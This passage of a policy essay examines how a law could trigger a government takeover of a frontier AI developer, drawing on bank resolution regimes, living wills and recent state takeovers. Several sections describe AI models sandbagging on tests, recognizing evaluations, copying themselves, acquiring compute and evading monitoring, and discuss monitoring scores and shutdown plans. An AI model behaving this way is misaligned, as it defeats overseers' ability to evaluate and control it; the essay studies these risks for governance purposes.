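A law has to say which developers it applies to before it can set a trigger. Many proposals use the amount of computation used to train a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that this is a poor guide to danger. California's SB 1047, a bill the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. At around the same time, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that almost certainly fell below that threshold but outperformed many larger models at mathematics and coding. It gained much of its ability from reinforcement learning and from using extra computation when answering.

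The count is also open to dispute. It might or might not include failed training runs or the computation used to produce artificial training data. A company could exploit such questions to stay just under the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead choose which companies to cover by size, measured for instance by annual spending on AI research or computing.

Research spending is a sensible basis for deciding which companies must prepare for resolution. It cannot be the trigger for a takeover, because high spending is not evidence that a company has lost control of anything.

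### Five possible triggers for a takeover

No law makes dangerous capabilities, loss-of-control incidents or thefts a ground for taking over an AI developer. Under Mehta's proposal, companies and outside testers would report all three to a government clearinghouse, but the response would be restrictions that leave the managers in place.

**Dangerous-capability results.** Testers might measure whether a model can break into a defended network, or give a novice serious help with a biological weapon. The developer's own staff usually test first, and outside contractors or a government institute may test again. Developers already publish capability thresholds, but they can rewrite them. Mehta notes that Anthropic's February 2026 policy put roadmaps and risk reports in place of earlier commitments to pause.

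Test results can understate or overstate the risk a model poses. Models often do better with more computing time, so a tester with a small computing budget may miss some of what they can do. Results seem to have overstated the risk from Fable 5 in June, when officials acted on findings that weaker models could largely reproduce. A trigger should therefore compare the model with what is already available. There is also evidence that some models can recognize a test and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Because it is much easier for a model to hide an ability than to fake one, test results are a safer basis for imposing restrictions than for lifting them.

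**Loss-of-control incidents.** This trigger would rely on evidence of what a model has done, such as copying itself to another machine, acquiring computing power without permission or evading monitoring. The main source would be the developer's logs, checked against reports from cloud providers and employees. A software bug or a tester's instructions can leave much the same traces as a model pursuing its own goals. Developers that monitor carefully will find more incidents than careless ones, so a simple count would penalize the careful developers. Incidents in ordinary use can help identify a model that behaves well only when tested, because it may not have known it was being watched, but a model good enough at evading monitoring might leave no record.

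**Theft of weights.** Security staff would look for unusual data transfers and logins, and an intelligence agency might find the stolen copy abroad. Investigators may need weeks to tell a theft from a failed attempt, and Mehta's clearinghouse would record confirmed and suspected compromises separately. A takeover cannot recover a copy that has left the country. It makes sense only if the company cannot protect its remaining models, so the trigger should require both a theft and a failure to fix the weakness. Otherwise a foreign government could put an American rival into resolution by stealing its weights. A model's behaviour in tests matters little here, unless the model helped to move the weights.

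**Rapid automation of AI research.** If models do most of a developer's research, its capabilities might advance faster than outsiders can check them, and ninety days would be a long time to wait. An authority could measure how much research happens without human direction, or how long each new gain in ability takes, but neither measure has an agreed unit, and both would depend on the developer's records. A company whose models write nearly all its code may still have to wait for people to choose the experiments, and faster progress may come from more chips rather than automation. A model could deliberately underperform on a research test while doing its best on the company's own projects, so output from real work is probably better evidence.

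**Insolvency.** Auditors can check a developer's cash, debts and unpaid cloud bills, and the European "likely to fail" standard would let the authority act before a cloud provider switched off the servers. Inability to pay bills is a better test than losses, because developers can lose money for years while investors keep funding them, and a new investment can transform their accounts overnight. Sandbagging would not affect this test, but it could lead an authority to approve the sale of a model that is more dangerous than it looks.

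### Mehta's safety buffers

Mehta's proposal is the most detailed published attempt to put numbers on some of these triggers. It covers the models that developers use internally for research, testing and production, which are often more capable than the models they have released. Each model receives three scores, and worse scores mean tighter controls, much as banks must hold more capital against riskier assets.

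Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR) estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

ECAR(m) = C(m) × A(m) × R(m)

C is the effective computation used to train model m. A is the model's autonomy, from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous system in the industry. R is its reach, also from 0 to 1, relative to the most widely deployed model. A small minimum value for R prevents a powerful model in a sealed environment from scoring as harmless.

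Cumulative Red-Team Hours (CRTH) measures how thoroughly experts have tried to make the model misbehave:

CRTH(m) = Σ hᵢ × ιᵢ × αᵢ

For each evaluator i, h is the number of hours, ι is independence from the developer, and α is the level of access. Full access to the model's internals has a weight of 1.0, while questioning the model through an ordinary interface has a weight of 0.2.

The Alignment Robustness Score (ARS) runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistently a model behaves safely under hostile prompts and in long, unfamiliar tasks. It combines results from a standing set of tests, but Mehta gives no formula for it.

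An appendix gives the example of a hypothetical Model X, an internal research agent with about 400 users. Its training took 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Its autonomy is 0.70, with a plausible range of 0.55 to 0.85, because it has many tools and a lasting memory but cannot deploy code by itself. Its reach is 0.15, with a range of 0.10 to 0.25, because it writes to a system that feeds the company's products. Multiplying the central estimates gives an ECAR of 3.15 × 10²⁵. Mehta instead uses the upper ends of the ranges, which give about 6.4 × 10²⁵ and put Model X above the strictest tier's threshold of 5 × 10²⁵. The autonomy range is wide because the company disclosed only part of what the agent can use, which contributed to the stricter rating.

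In Mehta's example, the company's own team has tested Model X for 1,200 hours, a contractor for 400 and a government institute for 80. Weighting reduces these to 360, 196 and 32 hours, and the total of 588 is below the minimum of 1,000. The robustness score of 0.62 is also below its minimum of 0.75. The company must therefore isolate the model's network, suspend its link to the product systems until an independent audit, stop adding users and tools, and submit to independent evaluation. The thresholds are illustrative, and Mehta reports no experiments.

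Two kinds of trigger determine how strict the controls are. A company's scores over a period ranging from the past few weeks to the past few quarters set the basic level, so it gains little by looking good on a single day. A forward-looking trigger, such as a test result above a threshold declared in advance, can tighten controls at once. Requirements also rise when capabilities are growing quickly across the industry. For Systemically Important AI Institutions, requirements depend on the laboratory's whole footprint as well as on each model. The shutdown plans that Mehta derives from living wills could be the final step in such a system.

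The scoring would need changes before it could trigger a takeover. Autonomy is scored relative to the industry's leader, so an unchanged model looks safer whenever a rival builds something more autonomous. If that halved Model X's autonomy score, its cautious ECAR would fall to about 3.2 × 10²⁵, and it would leave the strictest tier. A takeover trigger therefore needs a fixed scale for autonomy. The doubts about training computation also apply to ECAR, although the word "effective" leaves room for an adjustment. A model that recognizes the standing tests could also earn a high robustness score. Weighting testers by independence and access should reduce this risk but cannot eliminate it.

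Mehta openly acknowledges many of the proposal's other weaknesses. Companies have a strong incentive to improve their scores without reducing the danger, so the proposal includes standard scoring tables, disclosure of both the company's figures and the standardized ones, and outside audits. Critics could still object that the scores are estimates based on other estimates and might give false reassurance. The scheme would start as a voluntary pilot and assumes that major laboratories will comply. The agencies Mehta has in mind, Commerce's export-control bureau and the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have no power to demand the reports.

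### An illustrative ladder

A resolution law could combine these pieces with the bank timetable. Nobody has enacted or proposed the following sketch in this form, and its deadlines are only examples.

| Step | What starts it | What the authority does | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrictions | Independent testers confirm a capability above a published line, or a serious incident occurs | Isolates the model and freezes wider use; the developer writes a repair plan | Immediate; plan within 14 days |
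| On-site official | The plan is inadequate, the developer breaks a restriction, or it has hidden an incident | Posts an official with full access, who must approve large training runs and any transfer of weights | Written review every 30 days |
| Takeover | The developer defies the official, or cannot contain the model under its present managers | Replaces the managers and secures the weights | Court ruling within 24 hours |

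Suppose testers find that an internal research agent can break into well-defended networks far more reliably than any model on the market. The restrictions apply that day, just as limits apply to an undercapitalized bank once it has notice of its capital category. Two weeks later the company submits a plan that relies on the agent's good behaviour in the company's own tests. The authority rejects the plan and sends an official, who discovers in the fifth week that the managers have continued training a successor on a separate cluster without approval. The authority then asks the court for a takeover. The judge has to decide whether the testers' finding met the legal definition and whether the managers broke the rules, but does not have to predict what the successor might do.

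Officials could move a company up one step on their own judgment, but a takeover would need the agreement of a second body, as under Title II. If an official had been on site for 90 days and the danger remained, the authority would have to take over the company or explain to the legislature why it was waiting, and explain again every 30 days. A developer could come down a step only if evaluators with full access to the model's internals agreed that the problem was gone. A good test score alone would not be enough, since the model might be sandbagging.

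The proof required should become more demanding at each step, because a false alarm at the lowest step causes a few weeks of delay, while one at the highest means the owners lose their company. Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that American agencies would need new legislation from Congress to license AI models, and that ordinary administrative procedure may be too slow for the technology. Both points probably apply to a ladder of interventions like this one, so the statute would have to authorize immediate restrictions, with a hearing afterward.

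Developers might respond by looking less hard for incidents. A company that conceals an incident would go straight to the second step. This is meant to make honesty the better choice, but it works only if employees, cloud providers or outside testers have a fair chance of exposing the concealment. Insolvency needs a separate route, because a developer that can no longer pay the people guarding its weights may have only days left. The authority would have to be able to go directly to a takeover.

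## A failing bank compared with a dangerously successful AI developer

Nearly every rule in a bank resolution law assumes a firm that has run out of money or soon will. An AI developer could run out of money too, but it could also suffer a grave accident or a theft while it still has plenty of cash, or be solvent, valuable and dangerous because its systems work. Bank law suits an insolvent developer fairly well but a successful one badly, even though the successful developer is the strongest reason to have a takeover law.

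### A developer that runs out of money

In November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, suggested at a Wall Street Journal event that the US government could guarantee the debt that pays for the company's chips. She spoke of "the backstop, the guarantee, that allows the financing to happen", according to the Californian broadcaster KION. A guarantee would have made the loans cheaper and let OpenAI borrow more for each dollar of its own. Friar withdrew the remark the same day, writing that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point", according to Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*. The next day Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025). David Sacks, the White House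 AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout and said that if one leading AI company failed, others would take its place, Storyboard18 reported.

Senator Elizabeth Warren argued in a letter to the White House (Senate Banking Committee, 2025) that OpenAI might be deliberately tying itself to the government and the wider economy so that officials would have to rescue it. The company had lost $13.5 billion in the first half of 2025, more than three dollars for every dollar of revenue. Warren asked whether anyone in the administration had planned a backstop, and when they would use it. The White House did not reply, according to her office's *Warren Presses OpenAI CEO on Spending Commitments and Bailout Requests* (2026). In January she sent similar questions to OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, whose company had by then committed to spend nearly $1.4 trillion over eight years. A resolution law would answer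 most of these questions in advance by specifying which investors lose their money before the public pays anything.

There are good reasons to doubt that OpenAI is "too big to fail", meaning so large or so connected that a government feels compelled to rescue it. Leicht points out in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* that the US government rescued the carmakers in 2008–09 to protect jobs and Lockheed in 1971 because it made weapons. OpenAI employs few people, and a crash would weaken the claim that AI is strategically vital. Other companies could use its data centres and chips, so the losses would fall mainly on institutional investors. On this view, no ordinary saver would be ruined, so one of the main reasons for treating banks differently from other companies would not apply to OpenAI.

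The think tank New Consensus disagrees with Leicht about where the losses would end up. Banks lend to private credit funds, which lend to AI companies, often against chips whose price would collapse in a crash. Leicht concedes that OpenAI could hardly fail without dragging down much of the industry. The size of these effects is uncertain, but even if every lender could absorb its losses, a hospital that relied on a failed company's models would still need them the next morning. Leicht's argument against rescuing investors therefore does not remove the case for keeping the service running.

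New Consensus' *The Won't Get Fooled Again Act* is probably the most complete published design for that purpose. A council of agency heads would designate systemically important technology companies. A new federal corporation, "FDIC-Tech", would take over any of them that was failing or likely to fail, remove its managers and keep it operating. A frontier developer would then become a public research institute modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. Shareholders would lose everything. The system would be funded by a tax on advanced chips and large training runs, and by premiums based on each company's risk. Officials would price the company by counting its physical assets at liquidation value and any intellectual property that had already earned revenue, then subtracting its debts. They would pay nothing for expected future profits.

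Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders published a looser version, *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, in August 2026. They would split each company in two, with the research side resembling a national laboratory and the data centres operating like a water or electricity utility. They would bring salaries into line with the civil service and let dissatisfied employees leave. That seems a mistake, since the researchers are a large part of what the government would be acquiring. New Consensus would allow salaries tied to private-sector rates, with a cap.

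Both proposals treat the weights mainly as a public asset worth saving. New Consensus would forbid a failing company to delete them and would give academic researchers access under safety protocols. That makes sense if the company's only problem is too much debt. But if the model can break into well-defended networks, the authority needs to be able to delete the weights or lock them away.

### A developer after an accident or a theft

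A serious accident can turn a rich company into a poor one, but it takes time. Tokyo Electric Power was solvent until the Fukushima nuclear disaster of March 2011. The cost of compensating victims then made it dependent on public money, and in July 2012 a state-backed fund paid ¥1 trillion for a majority of its voting rights. An AI developer whose model had helped to cause many deaths might also run short of money as victims sued, customers left and investors refused to provide more.

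For the first few weeks, however, the company would still have money and its shares would still have value. Its lawyers would dispute whether the model had caused the harm. An authority that had to wait for insolvency would act long after the danger was greatest. A theft of weights might never make the company insolvent, since the developer would keep its own copy and could go on selling access to it. The law would therefore need a trigger that does not depend on the company's finances.

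An accident would make a takeover easier to defend politically, because the managers would have to explain what went wrong and a legislature would probably side with the officials who replaced them.

### What insolvency does for a bank regulator

Insolvency makes a bank easier for a regulator to take over, because the shares are worth almost nothing and the owners have little left to defend in court. New Consensus argues that its bank conversions are not expropriation, since the government takes nothing from shareholders who have already lost their money. That argument fails for an AI developer whose shares are worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and its shareholders could afford years of litigation.

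The managers of a failed bank have also lost their standing, so depositors do not campaign to keep them and few employees will resign in protest. At a successful AI developer, the staff may be loyal to the managers and hold valuable shares. OpenAI's board had full legal authority when it dismissed Altman in November 2023, but more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. An official sent in by the government could expect at least as much resistance, probably from customers and investors too.

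The greatest difference is that a bank harms people when it stops paying and lending, whereas a developer with a dangerous model harms them by carrying on. Everything in a bank resolution therefore aims to keep the bank open, but the authority taking over a developer has to stop one activity, perhaps permanently. Bank law is a useful guide to keeping the company's harmless models running, but it offers very little guidance on handling the dangerous one.

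### Who would be owed what

The rule that no creditor should end up worse off than in a liquidation shows how the two cases differ financially. Suppose a bank has $100 billion of assets on its books, funded by $60 billion of deposits, $30 billion of bonds and $10 billion of shareholders' capital. In an ordinary liquidation, the assets would fetch only $80 billion. Depositors rank first and would get their $60 billion, bondholders the remaining $20 billion, and shareholders nothing.

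Now suppose the authority takes over the bank, keeps it open and preserves $85 billion of value. The bondholders receive $25 billion, which is more than they would have received in liquidation, so the authority owes them nothing more. If it handles the takeover badly and they receive only $17 billion, it owes them $3 billion. The shareholders would have lost everything in either case, so they receive no compensation.

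A solvent developer, by contrast, might have shares worth $500 billion, roughly OpenAI's valuation in late 2025, and debts of $20 billion. If the authority takes over and switches off the most capable model, the rest of the business might be worth $120 billion, or $100 billion after the debts are paid. The payment now depends on what officials assume would have happened without a takeover. All the figures are illustrative.

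| Assumption about what would have happened | Value to the owners | Payment if they keep their shares | Payment if the state keeps the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| A liquidator sells everything for $200 billion | $180 billion | $80 billion | $180 billion |
| The company carries on as before | $500 billion | $400 billion | $500 billion |
| The company carries on, but the law bans the dangerous model | $150 billion | $50 billion | $150 billion |

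Bank law compares what owners receive with what they would have received in liquidation. Nobody could have forced this developer into liquidation, so its owners would say that the fair comparison is with what they would have had if the company had carried on. American constitutional law would mostly support them, because the Fifth Amendment normally requires the government to pay market value for property it takes. The full $500 billion is more than the Treasury paid out under its 2008 rescue programme.

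The government's best reply is that the owners never had a right to profit from something so dangerous. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a state need not pay a landowner for banning a use that existing property and nuisance law already forbade. The Court added that owners of personal property should expect new regulation, which might make it worthless. But in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), it held that the government must pay when it physically takes personal property. The government may therefore owe little if it orders a model switched off, but could owe a great deal if it seizes the model. Its position would be considerably stronger if a law had clearly banned the dangerous capability before the company built it.

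Temporary control can also be much cheaper than ownership. The US government took over the country's coal mines in 1943 to prevent a strike. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), the Supreme Court agreed that this was a taking, but the company received only about $2,200, for losses from a wage increase under government control. A few months under an official's control could cost an AI developer far more, though probably less than its whole value.

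### Time, copies and rivals

If regulators wrongly close a bank, a court can later award the owners money. Mistakes about a dangerous model can be permanent in both directions. No payment will undo an attack that regulators failed to prevent, and a takeover prompted by a false alarm could ruin a healthy company. Schneier and Sanders observe that frontier models lose their value within months as newer ones appear, so a developer that spent half a year under official control might never catch up. Bank law strongly favours letting regulators act first and hearing challenges later, which is harder to justify when the owners have so much to lose.

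The two kinds of crisis also move at different speeds. Trouble in a bank usually builds over years and then breaks out in hours. Depositors withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank on 9 March 2023 alone. Mehta notes that a credit cycle takes several years while AI capabilities advance over weeks to quarters, which leaves supervisors much less time to form a judgment. Investors would give no warning, since the share price of a company with an astonishing new model would probably rise. But once officials have noticed the danger and isolated the model, they may have somewhat more time to act than a bank regulator facing a run.

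Taking over an AI developer would also give the authority less complete control than taking over a bank. When the FDIC takes over a bank's loans, nobody else can collect the debts by copying the files, whereas a copy of a model's weights works as well as the original. Even if nobody has copied the weights, the developer may run its models in data centres that belong to several cloud providers, some of them abroad. The authority would need to give those providers orders at the same moment as it replaced the managers. If the developer had already published a model's weights, a takeover could not recall them, though it could still prevent the next model.

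When a bank closes, its rivals can help by taking over its customers. Sacks's assurance that other companies would replace a failed AI developer is comforting for the same reason, but much less so if the company is in trouble for building something dangerous, because the replacements may build it too. Schneier and Sanders put open and Chinese competitors only a few months behind the leading American laboratories. Taking over the leader might therefore delay the danger by only a few months, unless the danger came from the company's own carelessness. That delay could still be valuable if the government used it to repair vulnerable systems and apply the same limits to other developers within its reach.

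### When states took over firms that had not yet failed

One reply to all this is that governments do sometimes take control of companies that are still in business. Recent history offers several examples.

| Company | Legal ground | Speed | What the state controlled | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | A housing finance law of July 2008; both boards consented | Just over five weeks after the law passed | Both companies in full, though shareholders kept their shares | Still in conservatorship seventeen years later |
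| Gazprom Germania | Foreign trade law, then an energy-security law | Within days of the owner's order to liquidate it | The owner's votes and the choice of managers | State ownership after seven months |
| British Steel | A 2025 law on steel assets at risk of falling idle, then a 2026 nationalization law | One day in Parliament for the first law, two months for the second | The use of the plant, then ownership | State ownership after fifteen months; compensation disputed |

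Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac owned or guaranteed about half of American mortgages. Their regulator classed them as adequately capitalized in the summer of 2008, but investors doubted that they could survive their losses. In September the regulator took them over and replaced their chief executives. The Treasury promised each company up to $100 billion in return for preferred shares and the right to buy 79.9% of its ordinary shares. The companies eventually drew about $190 billion and paid the Treasury roughly $300 billion in dividends. Shareholders objected that the government was taking nearly all the profits, and in 2023 a jury awarded them $612 million. The two companies had not technically failed when the government acted, but they needed public money to stay in business.

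Germany's takeover of Gazprom Germania, which traded and stored gas for German customers, began while the company was solvent but ended much like a bank rescue. At the end of March 2022, a few weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, Gazprom gave up the company, and its obscure new Russian owner ordered its liquidation. The law required Germany's economics ministry to approve the change of owner, and it had not done so. On 4 April the ministry made the federal network regulator a trustee with the owner's votes and the power to dismiss managers. Russian sanctions then cut off much of the company's gas, and it needed billions of euros in state loans to buy replacements. By November it was close to insolvency, so the government reduced the owner's capital to zero and put in its own.

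British Steel is the closest case to the bank model, because the government copied that model. In April 2025 the Chinese owner, Jingye, was considering closing the blast furnaces at Scunthorpe, and the government took operational control (Fortune, 2026). The *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025* let ministers direct how a steelmaker used such assets. Jingye remained the owner, but the minister McDonald (2026) told Parliament that by May 2026 the public had paid about £484 million for wages, raw materials and other running costs. Talks about a sale had failed.

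A second law, the UK Parliament's *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Act 2026* (2026), followed on 15 July 2026 and provides for the transfer of a steelmaker's shares or property. It draws heavily on the Banking Act 2009, according to a minister in Hansard's *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Bill* (2026). An independent valuer assesses any compensation, and the main transfer powers expire after two years. Ministers used the powers almost at once, outside working hours and before Parliament had seen the regulations, for which a minister apologized. The same minister said the company had been losing money for some time and that compensation "could be nil", according to Hansard's *British Steel* (2026). The valuation must also take account of environmental liabilities. For an AI developer, the equivalent might be the claims of people its models had harmed.

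Jingye had bought the company for about £53 million in 2020, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese owner of British Steel seeks compensation after state takeover* (2026), and had begun consultations under an investment treaty before the transfer to the state. It dismissed the British offer as "virtually zero", according to the state-run Global Times's *China's Jingye Group demands full compensation from UK over British Steel nationalization* (2026). In late August it was still demanding payment for all its losses, according to Arnoldi's *Chinese steelmaker Jingye warns UK government may deter more international investment* (2026). The owners of a $500 billion AI company would surely fight harder than the owner of a loss-making steelworks.

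These cases answer only part of the objection. They show that a state can take control while the owners still hold their shares, and that legislators can adapt bank law to another industry within a few months. But none of these governments took over a thriving company because its product worked too well. Each acted to keep a vital service going, and each company was in financial trouble or soon would be. The British government justified its 2025 law by the risk that financially distressed owners would close plants, according to the Department for Business and Trade (2026). The Dutch order over the solvent chipmaker Nexperia in 2025 may be closer to the case of a successful AI developer, but the Dutch government also wanted to preserve production.

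The early months of state control at Gazprom Germania and British Steel suggest a way to reduce the initial cost of a takeover. The law could let an official exercise the owners' votes and run the developer while the owners kept their shares. The state would owe them some compensation for the period of control, but it would not have to pay $500 billion at the start, and a rich developer, unlike British Steel, could pay its own running costs. Since Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac spent so long under supposedly temporary control, the law should also set a date by which the government must either return the company or buy it.

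## Who writes the plan: the firm or the authority

An official who takes over a company needs a plan written in advance. In the United States, the bank writes the plan and regulators judge whether it would work, while in the euro area and the United Kingdom, the resolution authority writes it using information the bank must supply. American regulators proposed in 2026 to move part of the way towards the European arrangement, mainly because a failed bank does not run its own receivership. The same reason applies to an AI developer, which would not run its own takeover.

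### Title I plans and how regulators judge them

A Title I plan, written for ordinary bankruptcy, describes the banking group's ownership structure, assets, debts, main trading partners and pledged collateral, and what protects the insured bank from the group's riskier businesses. The regulators' rule also requires a strategy covering which companies would file for bankruptcy, which would keep running, and where they would find cash in the meantime. Each plan has a short public part and a much longer confidential one.

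The Federal Reserve and the FDIC review the plans together. They call a serious flaw a "deficiency" and a lesser one a "shortcoming". If both agencies find that a plan is not credible, the bank has to correct it. If it doesn't, they can raise its capital requirements or limit its growth. After two more years they can order it to sell parts of its business, though they have never done so.

Between 2012 and 2023, 163 institutions filed 914 plans. In April 2016, the agencies rejected the plans of Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, State Street and Wells Fargo, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies announce determinations and provide feedback on resolution plans* (2016). Bank of America, for example, had not finished its work on liquidity, the cash its businesses would need while the parent went bankrupt. The banks had until October to fix the problems. JPMorgan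 set up a company within the group to hold money that its subsidiaries could draw on in a crisis.

Four of the five satisfied the agencies by December (Federal Reserve, *Agencies announce determinations on October resolution plan submissions*, 2016), but Wells Fargo did not. The agencies barred it from setting up foreign banks or buying non-bank companies until it had corrected its plan, which took until April 2017.

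Jonathan Gould, who as Comptroller of the Currency supervises national banks and sits on the FDIC's board, thinks the agencies handled this badly. In *Remarks of Jonathan V. Gould* (2026), he points out that the agencies skipped a round of plans, issued guidance several times, and then failed more than half of the largest banks on expectations they had never published. His complaint about the procedure is fair, but the episode is also the best evidence that regulators can change a bank by judging its plan, since four of the country's largest banks fixed their plans within eight months.

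Later reviews were milder. In 2024 the agencies found weaknesses in how four of the eight largest banks planned to wind down their derivatives. The FDIC considered Citigroup's weakness a deficiency, but the Federal Reserve disagreed, so it counted only as a shortcoming. In May 2026 the agencies found no deficiencies or shortcomings in any of the eight banks' plans, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters* (2026).

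In September 2026, regulators published letters to 15 more banking organizations and raised doubts about American Express's plan. The company had stopped filing after a 2019 rule change and became subject to the requirement again in August 2024, when it moved into a stricter regulatory category (American Express, 2025). Its trouble is understandable after several years away from the exercise, and AI developers would probably have trouble too, since each would be writing its first plan.

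GAO also reports that the agencies have found fewer weaknesses in recent years. The letters cannot show whether the banks' plans have become more workable or the banks have only become better at passing review. Gould leans towards the second explanation, noting that neither Silicon Valley Bank nor Credit Suisse followed its plan when it failed.

### The American reforms of 2026

Since 2011 the FDIC has also required large insured banks to file a separate plan for the bank alone, which would go into FDIC receivership, not bankruptcy, if it failed. Gould spent much of the January speech criticizing these plans. Congress never asked for them, as it did for Title I plans. More importantly, Gould thinks whoever will carry out a plan should write it. Acting as receiver is the FDIC's job, so in his view the agency should not hand that job to the bank it would be seizing. Title I plans make more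 sense to him because in a bankruptcy the managers themselves put a restructuring plan to the court.

Gould also objects on practical grounds that teams at the banks and the agencies spend months or even years on documents that nobody could easily consult in an emergency. The regulators' comments have also led banks to reorganize their companies and set aside cash according to models that Gould, who used to validate them for banks, considers speculative. His suggestion that planning may have made the FDIC worse at resolving banks is much weaker. He cites an estimate by the law professor Michael Ohlrogge that failures have cost the agency at least an extra $45 billion over fifteen years, but the figure does not show that planning was the cause.

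Travis Hill, the FDIC's chairman, took a similar view in June, doubting the value of "lengthy narrative plans" about hypothetical failures, the ABA Banking Journal reported. Hill reasons that the FDIC and the bidders will decide how to sell a bank when it fails, so they need quick access to its data beforehand.

The FDIC's board proposed a new rule on 25 June. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *FDIC Proposes Overhaul of Resolution Planning Rule for Insured Depository Institutions* (2026), a bank would no longer have to choose a resolution strategy, invent a failure scenario or estimate its own value. It would instead supply a map of its computer systems, its daily cutoff times for processing deposits and loans, and a list of key staff who also work for other companies in the group. The FDIC would check that each filing met the requirements but would stop judging whether it was credible, and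 would drop the clause about possible enforcement. Banks would file every three years, with no public version. The size threshold would rise from $50 billion of assets to $100 billion, exempting 16 of the 48 banks that now file.

A second proposal would lower a bank's deposit insurance premiums if it showed that it could quickly fill an online data room for bidders, or gave the FDIC access to the systems holding that information. Sullivan & Cromwell's *FDIC Proposes Revisions to Insured Depository Institution Resolution Planning Rule* (2026) puts the discount at half a basis point (0.005 per cent) for each. A bank that pays premiums on $200 billion could save up to $20 million a year. *The FDIC Is Taking Back a Job It Handed 31 Big Banks* (Gayed, 2026) reports that in October the board also proposed to scrap a rule that made 31 big banks build their own systems for calculating how much of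 each customer's money the government insures.

The comment period on the planning rule closed on 31 August. The FDIC does not appear to have adopted a final version, but it has already excused currently covered banks from filing in 2027. Title I plans continue because the statute requires them, though Gould would ask for one only every five to ten years.

Bankers have largely welcomed the changes. American Banker's *Bank resolution planning should promote preparedness, not paperwork* compares resolution to disaster response, where nobody can plan every operation in advance. Critics fear that regulators will be less ready for the next failure. Bautzer (2026), in *Why watering down resolution plans is a bad idea*, argues that banking crises are avoidable even though bank failures are inevitable.

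*FDIC Readiness to Resolve Large Regional Banks*, a December 2024 report by the FDIC's inspector general that Gould cites against the plans, gives the critics some support. It found that the agency was not ready enough to resolve large regional banks. It attributed the poor state of the insured-bank plans partly to a moratorium from 2018 to 2021 and partly to a shortage of staff to review them. Asking banks for less during the moratorium did not make the FDIC readier. Under the new proposal, banks would no longer have to identify obstacles to their own resolution, so the FDIC's staff would have to find them in the data. The report still lists recommendations on staffing and training as unimplemented. The reform is sensible if the FDIC builds the expertise to find those obstacles itself, but risky if it doesn't.

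### Plans written by the authority

In the euro area, authorities rather than banks have written the plans from the start. The SRB writes them for the largest banks, and national authorities write them for smaller ones. The authority begins with the bank's recovery plan, in which managers describe how they would try to save the bank, and adds data that the bank submits on standard forms. It then chooses a strategy, decides which powers it would use and assesses possible obstacles.

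Even when the authority writes the plan, the bank must map the services its critical functions depend on and show that they could continue during a resolution. If the authority finds a serious obstacle, the bank normally has four months to propose a remedy. If the proposal is inadequate, the authority can order the bank to change its structure, sell assets or stop certain activities. An authority that writes the plan can therefore put at least as much pressure on a bank as one that only grades the bank's own plan.

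According to Zhang, Mervyn King, then governor of the Bank of England, supposedly coined the term "living will" in June 2009. King compared it to the will that any prudent person makes. Britain nevertheless gave the main decisions about resolution to the authority rather than the bank. The Bank of England's *Planning to fail* describes the strategies the authority chooses among: a bail-in, a transfer to a buyer or a temporary bridge bank, and an insolvency procedure that pays depositors first. The largest British banks must assess their own readiness and publish a summary, and the Bank of England publishes its view of each.

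### Dividing the work for an AI developer

An AI developer knows its own systems far better than any official. Its engineers know where the copies of a model are, which services would fail if it were switched off, and which passwords or approvals an outsider would need. But if the firm wrote the plan, its managers would be writing instructions for their own removal. They might leave out a data centre or describe a procedure that only works if they cooperate. They could also make the company look so hard to run that no government would dare to take it over.

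Suppose a developer writes that shutting down its most capable model safely would take ten days and require its present chief scientist. An official reading the plan could not tell whether this was true or whether the managers were trying to make themselves indispensable. The authority could find out by having its own engineers follow the written procedure on a less important model while the company's staff watched without helping. It has no similar test for a forecast of how customers and courts would react to a takeover. This is a good reason to ask the developer for facts and procedures and leave the strategy to the authority.

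Gould's principle leads to the same division, because new managers appointed by the authority would carry out the takeover. But the authority would know very little at first. The FDIC has resolved thousands of banks, yet its inspector general still found it unready for large regional ones, and no public body has run a frontier AI company. Until the authority had engineers who could question what a developer submitted, it would probably do better to require some analysis from the developer as well, including a list of the obstacles the developer expects. The FDIC's proposal to drop that requirement would be a poor model for a new authority.

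Plans also need to be updated much more often. A three-year-old plan could describe models the developer no longer uses and omit its most dangerous one. The authority could require an update before each large training run and whenever the company moves its weights to a new data centre. The FDIC's proposal includes a slower version of this, which would require banks to report material changes between filings.

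Rewards are harder to transfer from banks to AI developers. The FDIC can offer a discount because insured banks pay it premiums, but AI developers pay no equivalent charge. If legislators created a compulsory fund for AI accidents, they could lower the contributions of developers that passed a readiness test. Otherwise the authority would have to rely on penalties and would need the power to fine companies, and perhaps the executives who signed the plan, for false or missing information.

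Secrecy matters more for AI developers' plans than for banks' plans. The Federal Reserve (2025) released public sections of 64 banks' plans in August 2025, which describe the banks' structure but wouldn't enable a reader to rob them. A list of where a developer keeps its weights, and who can copy them, would greatly help a thief. Collecting such lists in one government office would create another target. *Full Remarks of Jonathan V. Gould* (Gould, 2026) cites a breach of bank data at the Comptroller's own office as a reason for agencies to explain how they protect what they collect.

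Shutdown procedures raise a problem that banks do not have, because AI developers use their models as agents that read internal documents and write code. If the danger is a model that evades control, the procedure for shutting it down should not be stored on any system the model can search, or in text that might end up in its training data. This part of the plan may be best kept on paper in a safe.

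### Safety frameworks as partial plans

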